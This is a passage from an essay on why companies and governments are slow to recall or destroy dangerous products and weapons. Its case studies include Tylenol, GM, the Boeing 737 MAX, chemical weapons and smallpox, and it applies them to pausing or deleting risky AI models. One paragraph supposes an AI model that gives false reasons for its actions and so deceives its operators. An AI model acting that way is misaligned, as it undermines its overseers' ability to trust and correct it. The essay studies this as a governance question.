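Companies can also fail to notice when scattered complaints become a pattern. Becker's Hospital Review's *Devicemakers often wait too long before recalling products, study finds* describes a University of Minnesota study that compared millions of device reports with recall records and found that makers tended to under-react. The more reports a device had, the more likely its maker was to respond too late. Staff who have seen hundreds of complaints that revealed no real problem may keep dismissing new ones after the rate has changed.

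### Tylenol, 1982

On 29 September 1982, people in and around Chicago began to die after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Somebody had opened bottles and put cyanide in the capsules, killing seven people. Tylenol was the best-selling painkiller in the United States and one of the company's most profitable products.

Several of the victims lived close together and three belonged to one family, and by the next morning local officials had connected the deaths and tested the capsules. Johnson & Johnson recalled the first suspect batch that same day and a second batch the day after. On 5 October it recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country, some 31 million bottles worth about $100 million at retail.

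After the first recall, the company took five days to decide on the more costly national one. By most accounts its chairman, James Burke, wanted a wider recall sooner than the authorities did. The FBI worried that a national recall would encourage the poisoner, and the FDA worried that it would spread panic. A copycat poisoning in California ended the disagreement.

Almost none of the things that slow other recalls applied to Tylenol. Cyanide kills within minutes or hours, so it was clear that the capsules had caused the deaths, and poisoned medicine was plainly a safety problem. The poisoned bottles had come from different factories, which suggested that someone had tampered with them in the shops, so managers could recall the product without admitting a mistake. The company could also keep selling Tylenol tablets while it redesigned the packaging, and sealed capsules were back on sale within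 months.

Investigators found cyanide only in bottles from the Chicago area, so the national part of this much-admired recall may have removed no poison, although nobody could have known that on 5 October. Johnson & Johnson went further in February 1986, when another woman died from a poisoned capsule. Nine days later, it stopped selling capsules without a prescription. This is one of the few cases of a financially healthy company permanently discontinuing a profitable product within days of a warning.

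Johnson & Johnson's culture may have helped in 1982, but Muralidharan points out that the company later took two years to recall products over complaints such as a bad smell. That hazard was much milder, and the cause was harder to find. A corporate culture that works only when the cause is obvious would be of limited use with AI.

### The General Motors ignition switch, 2004–2014

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and, as Jotwell describes, the airbags. A driver could lose power steering at speed and hit a tree without the airbags inflating.

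| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | GM's switch engineer approves a switch that does not meet the specification |
| November 2004 | GM opens a formal problem report on the Cobalt after a driver's knee turns off the engine |
| March 2005 | Engineers close the report, finding that no solution makes an acceptable business case |
| December 2005 | GM advises dealers to tell complaining customers to take heavy items off their key rings |
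| April 2006 | The switch engineer approves a stronger switch without changing the part number |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's crash report connects the switch to the failed airbags |
| April 2013 | Evidence in a lawsuit proves that GM changed the switch |
| 31 January 2014 | A GM committee decides on a recall |

GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company took so long to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* puts the delay at 11 years and reports that his team reviewed more than 41 million documents and interviewed over 230 people. The recall covered about 2.6 million cars. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the defect, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

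GM made its decisive mistake early, in 2004, when its engineers knew the cars could stall while moving but classified this as a customer convenience problem rather than a safety problem. They reasoned that a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, although other people at GM had designed the car to work that way. Fixing a convenience problem had to justify its cost, and a better switch would have added about a dollar to each car. A safety problem would have gone to different people, who would not have asked for a business case.

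GM had a committee of engineers from across the vehicle's systems who were supposed to recognise when a fault in one part affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). But the engineers who understood the airbags were looking at a stalling complaint that somebody had already labelled a nuisance.

After that, each group had part of the evidence. Lawyers saw the crash claims, and some ignored warnings that GM could face punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a product safety team tried to reproduce the drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. Investigators noticed that the airbag failures stopped with the 2008 models but could not tell why, because the new switch had the old part number. A trooper with no access to GM's engineering files worked out the connection between the switch and the airbag failures years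 before GM's investigators accepted it.

Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). Jennings (2016) sees the same pattern in other corporate scandals, where a problem grows for years while many people in the organisation know about it. After the lawsuit revealed the changed part, GM took another nine months to order the recall.

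Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, and GM dismissed 15 employees. Critics thought he was too lenient, and he chaired a law firm that worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that GM's top management had long considered stalling a safety defect. The group's separate *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* counted over 300 safety recalls for stalling.

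The dispute affects how long GM seems to have taken to decide. If stalling became a safety issue only when someone connected it to the airbags, GM took more than eight years to recognise the danger and nine months to decide. If stalling on a motorway was already a safety defect, GM recognised the danger in 2004 and took over nine years to decide. The critics have the better argument. GM did not need to know about the airbags to see that an engine should not cut out at speed, but the label allowed its engineers to go on believing that they had nothing to decide.

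As a cheap temporary measure, GM could have written to every owner in 2005 to say that nothing but the key should hang from the ignition. Instead, it gave this advice to dealers to pass on to customers who complained, and told all owners only when it announced the recall in 2014. Even then, many had to wait months for parts. *Is Time of the Essence?* (Verghese, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,221 car recalls, found that owners are less likely to bring a car in if they hear late about the repair. The wait for parts can therefore lead to deaths too.

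### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent wrong readings to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

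This time, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognized the problem quickly. Within nine days of the first crash, they had warned airlines about the sensor problem and told pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX within a day, although its airlines had the largest fleet of them, and European authorities followed. The FAA ordered the grounding on 13 March, 126 days after its first warning to pilots, and the order took effect within hours.

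The FAA had estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A congressional committee published the estimate a year later, and it looked like proof that the agency had knowingly risked lives.

The estimate is less damning than it sounds because it assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for roughly 45 years, with one crash every three years. At the end of 2018, airlines had only about 330 of these aircraft. For a fleet that size, the same risk per aircraft means one crash in about four decades, and roughly a 1% chance of another before the middle of March. An official who trusted those figures could reasonably have let the aircraft fly for a few months until the software was ready.

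The figures should not have been trusted, though. They were based on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would handle the fault correctly now that the FAA had warned them. Two crews had already faced the fault in service, on the same Lion Air aircraft. One landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the other crashed the next day. If each crew had only a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one of the two flights would have been about 2%. Two flights are a small sample, and neither crew had read the warning, but they were the only real evidence anyone had, and they suggested that the danger was far greater.

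Boeing had misclassified the danger years before the first crash. While certifying the aircraft, it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed pilots would react within seconds. Under the certification rules, the milder rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for checking the aircraft did not know about the change.

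Boeing also delayed repairing a smaller fault. In 2017 it discovered that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the aircraft. Its engineers decided the alert was not necessary for safety and scheduled the repair for 2020. Boeing told the airlines and the FAA about the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX from the start. In January 2013 it had grounded another new Boeing, the 787, after two battery failures in nine days that killed nobody. Only 50 787s were in service, so grounding them cost less. But the FAA also knew of nothing a 787 crew could do to make a burning battery safe, whereas it believed that MAX pilots had a procedure that worked. A workaround makes a fault look manageable, so people feel less need to stop using the product, even if the workaround depends on thousands of people remembering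 it under stress. GM's advice about key rings had a similar effect.

Boeing also had reason to fear that a grounding would be hard to end. It had expected to finish the software within months of the Lion Air crash. Once regulators had grounded the MAX, they reviewed much more than MCAS, and the aircraft did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. A suspension is reversible in principle, but the owner may not control when it ends. If an AI company pauses a model after a serious incident, customers, regulators or its own safety staff could want many other questions answered before the company restarts it.

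### Deciding what kind of fault it is

GM and Boeing each misclassified a fault for years, and no one who worked outside that category was required to look at it. Regulators can lose time this way too. Before the FDA can order a food recall, its scientists must complete a health hazard evaluation. In 12 of the inspector general's cases, the firm began its own recall before the evaluation was finished. The evaluation took a median of 111 days from when the FDA learned of the possible hazard.

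This was partly because staff disagreed about how much proof they needed. The law requires a "reasonable probability" of serious harm. Some officials took this to mean "water tight" evidence, others something less, and the FDA's procedures did not settle the matter. Firms that resisted a recall could also be slow to supply the information the scientists needed. In one case the FDA did finish in time, and sent a dietary supplement maker a formal letter threatening to order a recall. The company took three days to begin one, far less time than the FDA had taken to establish that it could make the threat.

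AI companies will face a worse version of this problem because they can describe odd behaviour in many harmless-sounding ways. A model that gives false reasons for its actions might be deceiving its operators, or it might be making an ordinary error. If engineers file the behaviour as a quality problem, a standing order to pause deceptive models would never take effect. They will instead weigh the problem against slow responses and customer complaints, and someone may ask for a business case for fixing it.

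The simplest remedy is to classify a problem by its worst plausible effect until someone shows that this effect cannot happen. Under that rule, GM's engineers would have had to prove that a stalled Cobalt was safe, which might have led them to discover the problem with the airbags. The person who lowers a rating should not be the one who would pay for the repair. A rating should also lapse when the system changes, as Boeing's rating of MCAS should have when MCAS became more powerful.

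This would produce many false alarms. Of the 577 vehicle investigations that NHTSA closed between 2009 and 2021, 268 led to no recall, even though they had passed a first screening. An AI company that paused a model for every odd log entry would rarely have it running. It could instead pause the model only when a second team could not establish within hours that a fault was harmless.

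## How long do states take to give up dangerous weapons?

General Motors took almost ten years to decide on a recall that it could announce in a day. By contrast, governments giving up dangerous weapons have often taken longer to destroy them than to decide to do so. The United States ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons in 1985 and finished in 2023, although for most of that time hardly anyone in government wanted to keep them. The total time is therefore a poor measure of reluctance, and we need to separate the time before the order from the time after it.

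Most of these cases were not crises. Nobody was dying when President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons or when South Africa took its atomic bombs apart, and the smallpox virus has been kept in two guarded laboratories for about four decades. The exception is a nuclear missile that its own engineers considered unsafe. It could have caused a catastrophe on any day for nearly 16 years, but officials treated it as urgent for only about two weeks in 1990.

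### Biological weapons, 1969–1973

In the 1960s the US Army kept stocks of germs and toxins for use against people and crops. The Vietnam War turned public opinion against them. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that the weapons were highly risky and had limited uses. The administration began a review in May 1969. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up the weapons. He said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

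Nixon set no date for destroying the stocks and asked the Defense Department to recommend how to do it. The Army began destroying the germs meant for people in May 1971, at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and finished a year later. It destroyed the last of the crop diseases in early 1973. The decision took six months and the disposal more than three years, although heat kills most germs in minutes. The Army spent nearly half of the disposal period drawing up plans and clearing them with health and environmental agencies before work began at Pine Bluff.

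The biological weapons had little value to the United States, because diseases are hard to aim and it could already deter its enemies with nuclear weapons. Nixon kept the stockpile of chemical weapons, which the military valued more, and promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal ones.

Nixon extended the US ban on biological weapons to toxins in February 1970, but in 1975 a Senate committee learned that the Central Intelligence Agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. Staff had kept it partly because it was difficult and expensive to make. An order to delete an AI model would likewise depend on everyone who holds a copy obeying it, including the people who worked hardest on the model.

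### Chemical weapons, 1985–2023

In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy its existing stockpile of more than 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents by September 1994. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the work as the deadline slipped. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991) predicted in its subtitle that the delays and rising costs would continue.

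| Date of estimate | Expected finish | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | September 1994 | $1.7 billion |
| 1988 | April 1997 | $3.1 billion |
| 1991 | July 1999 | $6.5 billion |
| 1995 | December 2004 | $11.9 billion |
| 2000 | No firm date for the last tenth | $14.9 billion |
| Outcome | July 2023 | Roughly $40 billion |

The later figures cover somewhat more work than the early ones, but the finish date still slipped by almost 29 years.

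Very little of this delay came from a wish to keep the weapons. Much of the stockpile was obsolete by 1985, and the Army wanted to replace it with binary weapons, which hold two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight. Congress linked the destruction of the old weapons to the new ones. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush renounced chemical weapons altogether. GAO's 1997 report *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* described general agreement that the stockpile had to be destroyed, and the dispute was over how to do it.

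The Army could once dispose of chemical weapons quickly by sinking them at sea. In August 1970, for example, it loaded nerve-gas rockets onto an old ship and sank it in the Atlantic. Congress outlawed such dumping in 1972, so the Army had to build plants that could take apart each munition, drain it and burn the contents without releasing any. A typical M55 rocket held nerve agent, explosive and propellant in one thin casing. By 1995, according to GAO's *Issues Related to DOD's Management*, the Army had spent about $2 billion and destroyed 2% of the stockpile. It had built two of nine planned incinerators, and only the one on Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, was working.

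People who lived near the depots feared emissions from the chimneys. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-484* (1992) moved the deadline to the end of 2004 and created citizens' commissions in the states with smaller stockpiles. Others proposed bringing the weapons to one national site or a few regional ones. This would have meant carrying nerve agent past many more towns and, as GAO pointed out, changing the law.

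Colorado and Kentucky, which held the last tenth of the stockpile, would not accept incineration. The Army had been studying neutralisation, in which chemicals or hot water break down the agent, but its officials told GAO in 1995 that the method could not be ready by 2004. The Army began using it on mustard agent in Maryland in 2003, earlier than the officials had predicted, but the main plants in Colorado and Kentucky did not start work until 2016 and 2020. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket on 7 July 2023.

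The Army had finished the other nine-tenths in January 2012, so the overrun of almost 29 years can be roughly divided in two. About 17 years came from the technical problems, environmental permits and disputes that slowed the whole programme, and the remaining eleven and a half from the two states that wanted another method. Cost is harder to separate because it resulted mostly from delay and new safety requirements. Congress complained about the bills but kept paying them.

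Waiting was also dangerous. The 1995 audit identified the stored M55 rockets as the largest safety risk, and the Army could not predict how long they would stay stable. After seven years and more than $300 million spent on emergency planning, nearby communities were still not fully prepared for an accident. Opponents of incineration were therefore accepting a longer risk from the rockets in return for less smoke. No catastrophe happened in storage, but that does not prove that accepting that risk was the right choice.

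Very little of this delay would apply to AI, because deleting a model leaves no toxic material to dispose of and does not require a town's consent.

### A missile that its own engineers thought unsafe

The closest parallel to a misbehaving AI system is probably the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that American bombers carried from 1972. Some of these bombers stood on alert beside runways, fuelled and armed, so they could take off before a Soviet attack arrived. An engine fire or a collision with another aircraft could have burned the warhead. Its ordinary explosive might then have detonated and scattered plutonium over about 100 square kilometres, and engineers could not rule out a nuclear explosion.

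In 1968 the government had adopted a standard requiring that any such accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation. By 1972 Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons, had a way to meet it. Sandia's system has two switches that must both close before the warhead can arm. One closes only after a coded signal from the crew, and the other responds only to the motion of a real flight. The engineers were confident that an accident would defeat each switch less than once in a thousand times, so if the two fail independently, it would defeat both less than once in a million. A third part is designed to break in a fire before the switches do, which leaves the warhead incapable of a nuclear detonation.

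New weapons began to receive this system in 1977, but the older ones were a problem. Sandia had begun reviewing them in 1970 and later gave priority to those carried by aircraft, because of past crashes and repeated trouble with one type of safety switch. A letter reproduced in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* lists the SRAM warhead among the weapons reviewed. In November 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler sent the findings to the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, and urged it to modify or retire the older weapons.

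Recognition therefore took a few years at most, but the decision took much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1974 | Sandia warns the Atomic Energy Commission |
| September 1980 | An alert B-52 carrying SRAMs burns for hours in North Dakota; wind keeps the flames away from the missiles |
| 1984 | The government begins to modify older weapons in the stockpile |
| 1985 | A presidential task group calls the delay since 1973 "distressing" |
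| 1988 | A second review finds that "attention to safety has waned" |
| May 1990 | Laboratory scientists tell a Senate subcommittee that the SRAM-A should come off alert |
| June 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney takes it off alert |

The scientists were unanimous, and their impromptu testimony seems to have surprised both departments responsible for the missile, according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990). Cheney acted about two weeks later.

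Congress then asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to examine the safety of the whole arsenal. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious problems had been neglected for at least a decade. Only about half the stockpile had Sandia's modern safety system. The panel thought Cheney had not gone far enough, because the Air Force had kept the SRAM-A in its war reserve. In a crisis, crews would have hurriedly reloaded the missiles onto bombers, when an accident was more likely.

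The government had some reasons to delay so long. No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, and none had scattered plutonium since the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert in 1968. Alert bombers were also part of the country's defence against a surprise attack, so the missile still had a high value.

A less respectable reason was that officials always expected a better missile soon. Improving old weapons came second in the budget to producing the new ones that were supposed to replace them. Each year, it could seem wasteful to repair a missile that was about to be retired. But in 1989 officials still did not expect to replace the SRAM-A completely before 1998, and Bush cancelled its successor in 1991. An AI company that releases a new model every few months could easily make the same argument for not fixing the current one.

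None of this justified keeping the missile on alert. The Air Force could have kept its bombers under Sandia's request. Crews could have unloaded the SRAM-A, stored it nearby and armed the aircraft with safer bombs. This would only have suspended the missile's use, much as pausing an AI model suspends the model's use.

Publicity may have caused the removal. The panel noted that it followed public disclosure, and it came within two weeks, whereas private warnings had failed for almost 16 years. But the Berlin Wall had fallen six months before the hearing, and a bomber on alert was worth much less in 1990 than in 1974. The evidence had also improved. In the late 1980s faster computers let scientists model accidents in three dimensions, and they found that some warheads were more likely to detonate than anyone had believed. We cannot tell how Cheney would have responded to the same testimony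 in 1980.

The government also acted promptly in private when the new calculations exposed a danger in some nuclear artillery shells. Officials had the shells modified, and the Drell panel called their response exemplary. One likely reason they moved faster in this case is that the Army could keep using the repaired shells, whereas the Air Force had to take the SRAM-A off its alert bombers.

The panel was less sure what to do about the Trident II, a new submarine missile whose warhead, the W88, lacked a safer type of explosive. Using that explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or accepting a somewhat shorter range or smaller explosions. The panel called the choice tough and asked for a review, but the Navy kept the original design. But by the mid-1990s most of the panel's concerns had gone away, largely because the military had retired the older weapons, according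 to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The end of the Cold War probably did more for safety than the panel's warnings did.

The Drell panel wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon could stay in service only if someone had shown it was safe. Under the same rule, General Motors might have acted on its ignition switch years earlier.

### Smallpox and the date that keeps moving

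Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in 1977. A year later the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked upstairs. By the mid-1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) had gathered all known stocks of the virus in two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in the Soviet Union, and in 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying the stocks.

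WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes repeated delays in destroying the virus. Experts proposed to destroy it by the end of 1993, but other scientists objected. The experts then proposed June 1995, and WHO's executive board put off the discussion. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, chose June 1999, on condition that it confirmed the decision first. When WHO surveyed its members in 1998, 74 of the 79 countries that replied favoured destruction and only one opposed it. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) records that the Assembly nevertheless allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 the Assembly approved further "temporary" retention without setting a date.

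The two countries that held the smallpox virus were the ones that most wanted to keep it. In 2011 they asked for more time, while Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed. The World Health Assembly granted a three-year delay, not the five years the United States wanted, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. In 2014 Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, was still urging the Assembly to "destroy the virus and be done with it", The Independent reported.

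People who want to destroy the smallpox stocks point out that no security is perfect and that most people alive today have never had the vaccine. Manufacturers make that vaccine from a different virus, and scientists already have the full smallpox genome. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) reports that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the live stocks. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* also argues that if WHO had destroyed the virus in 1996, nobody could now build it from its published sequence. This is mistaken, because researchers had already published a complete genome in 1993.

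The main argument for keeping the virus is that it is needed to develop drugs. American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first treatment for smallpox, in 2018. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most of WHO's expert advisers that year thought live virus was still needed to develop a second drug that works in a different way, in case the first one fails. They were divided about whether diagnostic tests needed it, and most saw no need for it in making safer vaccines. Supporters also hope that smallpox research will help against mpox, a related disease, but in trials, tecovirimat did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo.

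Destroying the known stocks would also leave other sources of smallpox. In 2014 staff at an American government laboratory found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus. Two years later WHO's advisers heard that scientists had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. These events weaken the arguments both for and against destruction. It would not end the danger, and it would be less final than it once seemed because a government that needed the virus could probably make it again.

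The advisers' aims have tended to grow as the research succeeds. Scientists sequenced the genome, then developed better vaccines and a drug, and now they want another drug. Each of these aims is reasonable, and the two laboratories pass regular inspections. But because the virus can be destroyed at any time and not easily recovered afterwards, there is always an argument for waiting another few years. The same argument applies to preserving the weights of a dangerous AI model.

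By 2024 the Assembly had stopped describing destruction as imminent. It endorsed keeping the virus for research. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the next review as 2029 or sooner. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, was absent from the Assembly that May, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* (2026). Carrying out a future vote for destruction would therefore need the cooperation of a country that no longer takes part.

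WHO has found it easy to destroy material that nobody wanted. Once scientists had sequenced the virus in the forgotten vials, they destroyed all the samples in front of witnesses.

### South Africa takes six bombs apart

South Africa had built six atomic bombs in secret by 1989 and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in September of that year and soon asked officials how to end the programme. He gave the written order to end it in February 1990. Technicians began dismantling the bombs that summer and had melted down the last of the uranium by September 1991. De Klerk told the public about the programme in March 1993, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked the country's account.

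| Case | Was it a crisis? | Time to decide | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | No | About 6 months from the start of the review | More than 3 years |
| US chemical weapons | No, though the rockets were a lasting hazard | Unclear | Almost 38 years |
| SRAM-A missile | Yes, though officials treated it as one only in 1990 | More than 15 years from Sandia's warning | Less than 6 months, to take it off alert |
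| Smallpox virus | No | Still undecided 40 years after the first recommendation | Not started |
| South African bombs | No | About 5 months | About 18 months |

South Africa moved quickly partly because it had only six bombs of a simple design, which did not require a network of disposal plants. The programme was also secret, so the government did not have to consult neighbours.

The bombs had also lost most of their value to the government. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and South Africa wanted to escape its isolation. De Klerk gave reasons like these, but many observers suspected that the white government also wanted to keep a future black-led government from inheriting the bombs. If they were right, South Africa dismantled the bombs partly to keep them out of others' hands, as with the scuttling at Scapa Flow, and we should expect an owner in that position to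 act quickly.

The government was less willing to part with the highly enriched uranium. It kept more than 200 kilograms, enough for several new bombs, under international inspection. Later South African governments resisted American requests to give it up.

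## Is delay caused by sunk costs or by sensible caution?

The smallpox virus has been preserved for decades on the argument that it is worth waiting a little longer, and that kind of argument is sometimes a good one. An owner who destroys valuable assets at every warning will often destroy harmless ones, so slowness alone does not prove bias. To say that a delay was too long, we need some idea of how long a sensible owner would have waited.

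### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose a company is warned that its AI model, which has residual value V, may be dangerous. The model is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous model could cause a loss L. An investigation would settle the question, but a dangerous model has probability h of causing the loss before the investigation ends.

Destroying the model now costs V for certain. If the company waits and the model proves safe, it loses nothing. If the model proves dangerous, the company destroys it after all and loses V, and it has also run the risk of losing L in the meantime. The average cost of waiting is therefore pV + phL, and waiting is cheaper than destroying when

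(1 − p)V > phL

The left side is what the company saves, on average, by not destroying a safe model, and the right side is the average damage during the wait.

Suppose the model is worth $10 billion and has a one in ten chance of being able to cause a $1 trillion disaster. The left side is then $9 billion and the right side is $100 billion times h, so the two are equal when h is 9%. If h is lower, the company should investigate before it destroys anything. That threshold is surprisingly high given the size of the possible loss.

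The company can also pause the model while it investigates. If the pause costs $0.1 billion in lost business and removes the danger while it lasts, the average costs are as follows.

| Chance that a dangerous model strikes during the wait (h) | Keep running and investigate | Destroy now | Pause and investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 billion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |
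| 9% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 20% | $21 billion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |

Even if h is 1%, pausing the model saves $0.9 billion compared with keeping it running. Keeping it running is cheapest only if h is below 0.1%, and destroying it immediately is never cheapest.

A pause might fail in practice, because someone could steal a copy of the weights or staff could restart the model by accident, as Microsoft staff did with Tay. But in this example, destroying the model would be better than pausing it only if a dangerous model had almost a 9% chance of causing the disaster while it was supposed to be off.

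Nobody knows p, h or L for a real model, and the choice between running and destroying it depends heavily on them. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, for example, the break-even h falls from 9% to 0.9%. The case for pausing depends less on them. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 1% instead of 10%, pausing is still better than running whenever h is above 1%.

The formula also assumes that the wait will settle the question. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each week. A one-week investigation is well worth the risk, but a ten-week one is not, because the total risk passes 9% in the tenth week. If every Monday a company expects an answer by Friday, it will find each week's wait justified and could still be waiting at the end of the year. Ten weeks without a disaster should hardly reassure it, because they lower the probability that the model is dangerous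 only from 10% to about 9.1%. Officials made a similar mistake with the SRAM-A missile, whose replacement they always expected within a few years. A company should base its estimate of the wait on how long its past investigations took.

### Why past spending does not count

All four quantities in the formula concern the future. If one company spent $2 billion training its model and another spent $20 billion, but both models are worth $10 billion from now on, the companies should make the same decision.

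Replacement cost can matter, though, and people easily confuse it with past spending. A company that could train an equally good model for $3 billion would lose about $3 billion by deleting the old one, plus the business it missed in the meantime. Its V is probably well below $10 billion, so it should be more willing to delete the model.

Reluctance to lose something valuable is also different from sunk-cost bias. When TEPCO staff at Fukushima objected that seawater would ruin a reactor, they were worried about the value it still had. They may have greatly overestimated that value, but it is reasonable for an owner to consider it.

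### An owner who pays for only part of the damage

An unbiased owner can still wait much too long if other people bear most of the loss. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, which is 5% of the damage in the example. If it counts only its own losses, its break-even h is 180%, which is higher than any probability can be. The company would therefore investigate rather than destroy the model, even if a dangerous model were certain to cause the disaster first.

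The company would not even pause the model. At an h of 1%, running the model during the investigation causes $1 billion of damage on average, but the company bears only $50 million of that, and pausing would cost it $100 million. Sunk costs don't explain the delay, because the company has done its arithmetic correctly and ignored what it has already spent. Sensible caution doesn't explain it either, because the delay makes sense for shareholders but leaves everyone else to bear most of the damage.

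A role-play from the 1970s suggests that people slip into this way of thinking easily. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong asked groups to play the managers of a company that sold a dangerous drug called Panalba. None of the 57 groups that received the standard instructions would withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to keep it on the market. Yet 97% of people who answered a separate questionnaire called such a decision irresponsible. The players had not put their own money into Panalba or developed it, and Armstrong attributed their decisions to the role itself. They may have been more callous than real managers because no real patients were at risk, but they also had no real profits to protect.

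Officials can also have a reason to order destruction too soon, if they would take the blame for a disaster but lose nothing when a company deletes a safe model.

### Do people throw good money after bad?

The best-known experiment on escalation of commitment is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played the finance chief of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for product development, and the rest read that somebody else had chosen. The students then read that, five years later, the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own chosen division had kept losing money gave it about $13 million on average. The division funded first got an average of between about $8 million and $9.5 million in the other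 three groups, where it had recovered, been chosen by somebody else, or both.

Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's scenario into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants gave more to divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. However, Staw had asked the students who chose a division to justify their choice in writing, and the Polish study left this step out. If people escalate because they have committed themselves to defending their decision, the omission removed part of the cause. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one other attempt, with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation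 of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. The effect may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested how past spending itself affects decisions. In one scenario, a company has completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a radar-evading plane when a rival starts selling a faster, cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million anyway. In another version, given to 60 other students, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed building such a plane for $1 million. Only 10 agreed.

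The second group might have thought that a plane built for $1 million would be poor, so Arkes and Blumer repeated that version with a budget of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But these students were deciding whether to spend ten times as much as the first group, so neither comparison held both the finished plane and the remaining cost constant. The gap of nearly 70 percentage points is probably too wide for this problem to explain fully.

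Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money, which is weaker than its reputation. At a university theatre, they randomly gave some buyers of $15 season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. During the first half of the season, people who had paid in full used an average of 4.1 tickets each, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. The sample was 54 people, and the first-half result was significant only because they tested for a difference in one direction. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one, which is odd.

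Their most relevant finding for dangerous assets is that past spending made people more optimistic. Students who read that the company had already spent $9 million on the plane put its chance of financial success at 41%, against 34% for those who read that it had spent nothing. If managers make the same error about danger, it will bias their estimate of p. A manager who had put years into a model would sincerely believe the warning was weak, and would not mention the money already spent.

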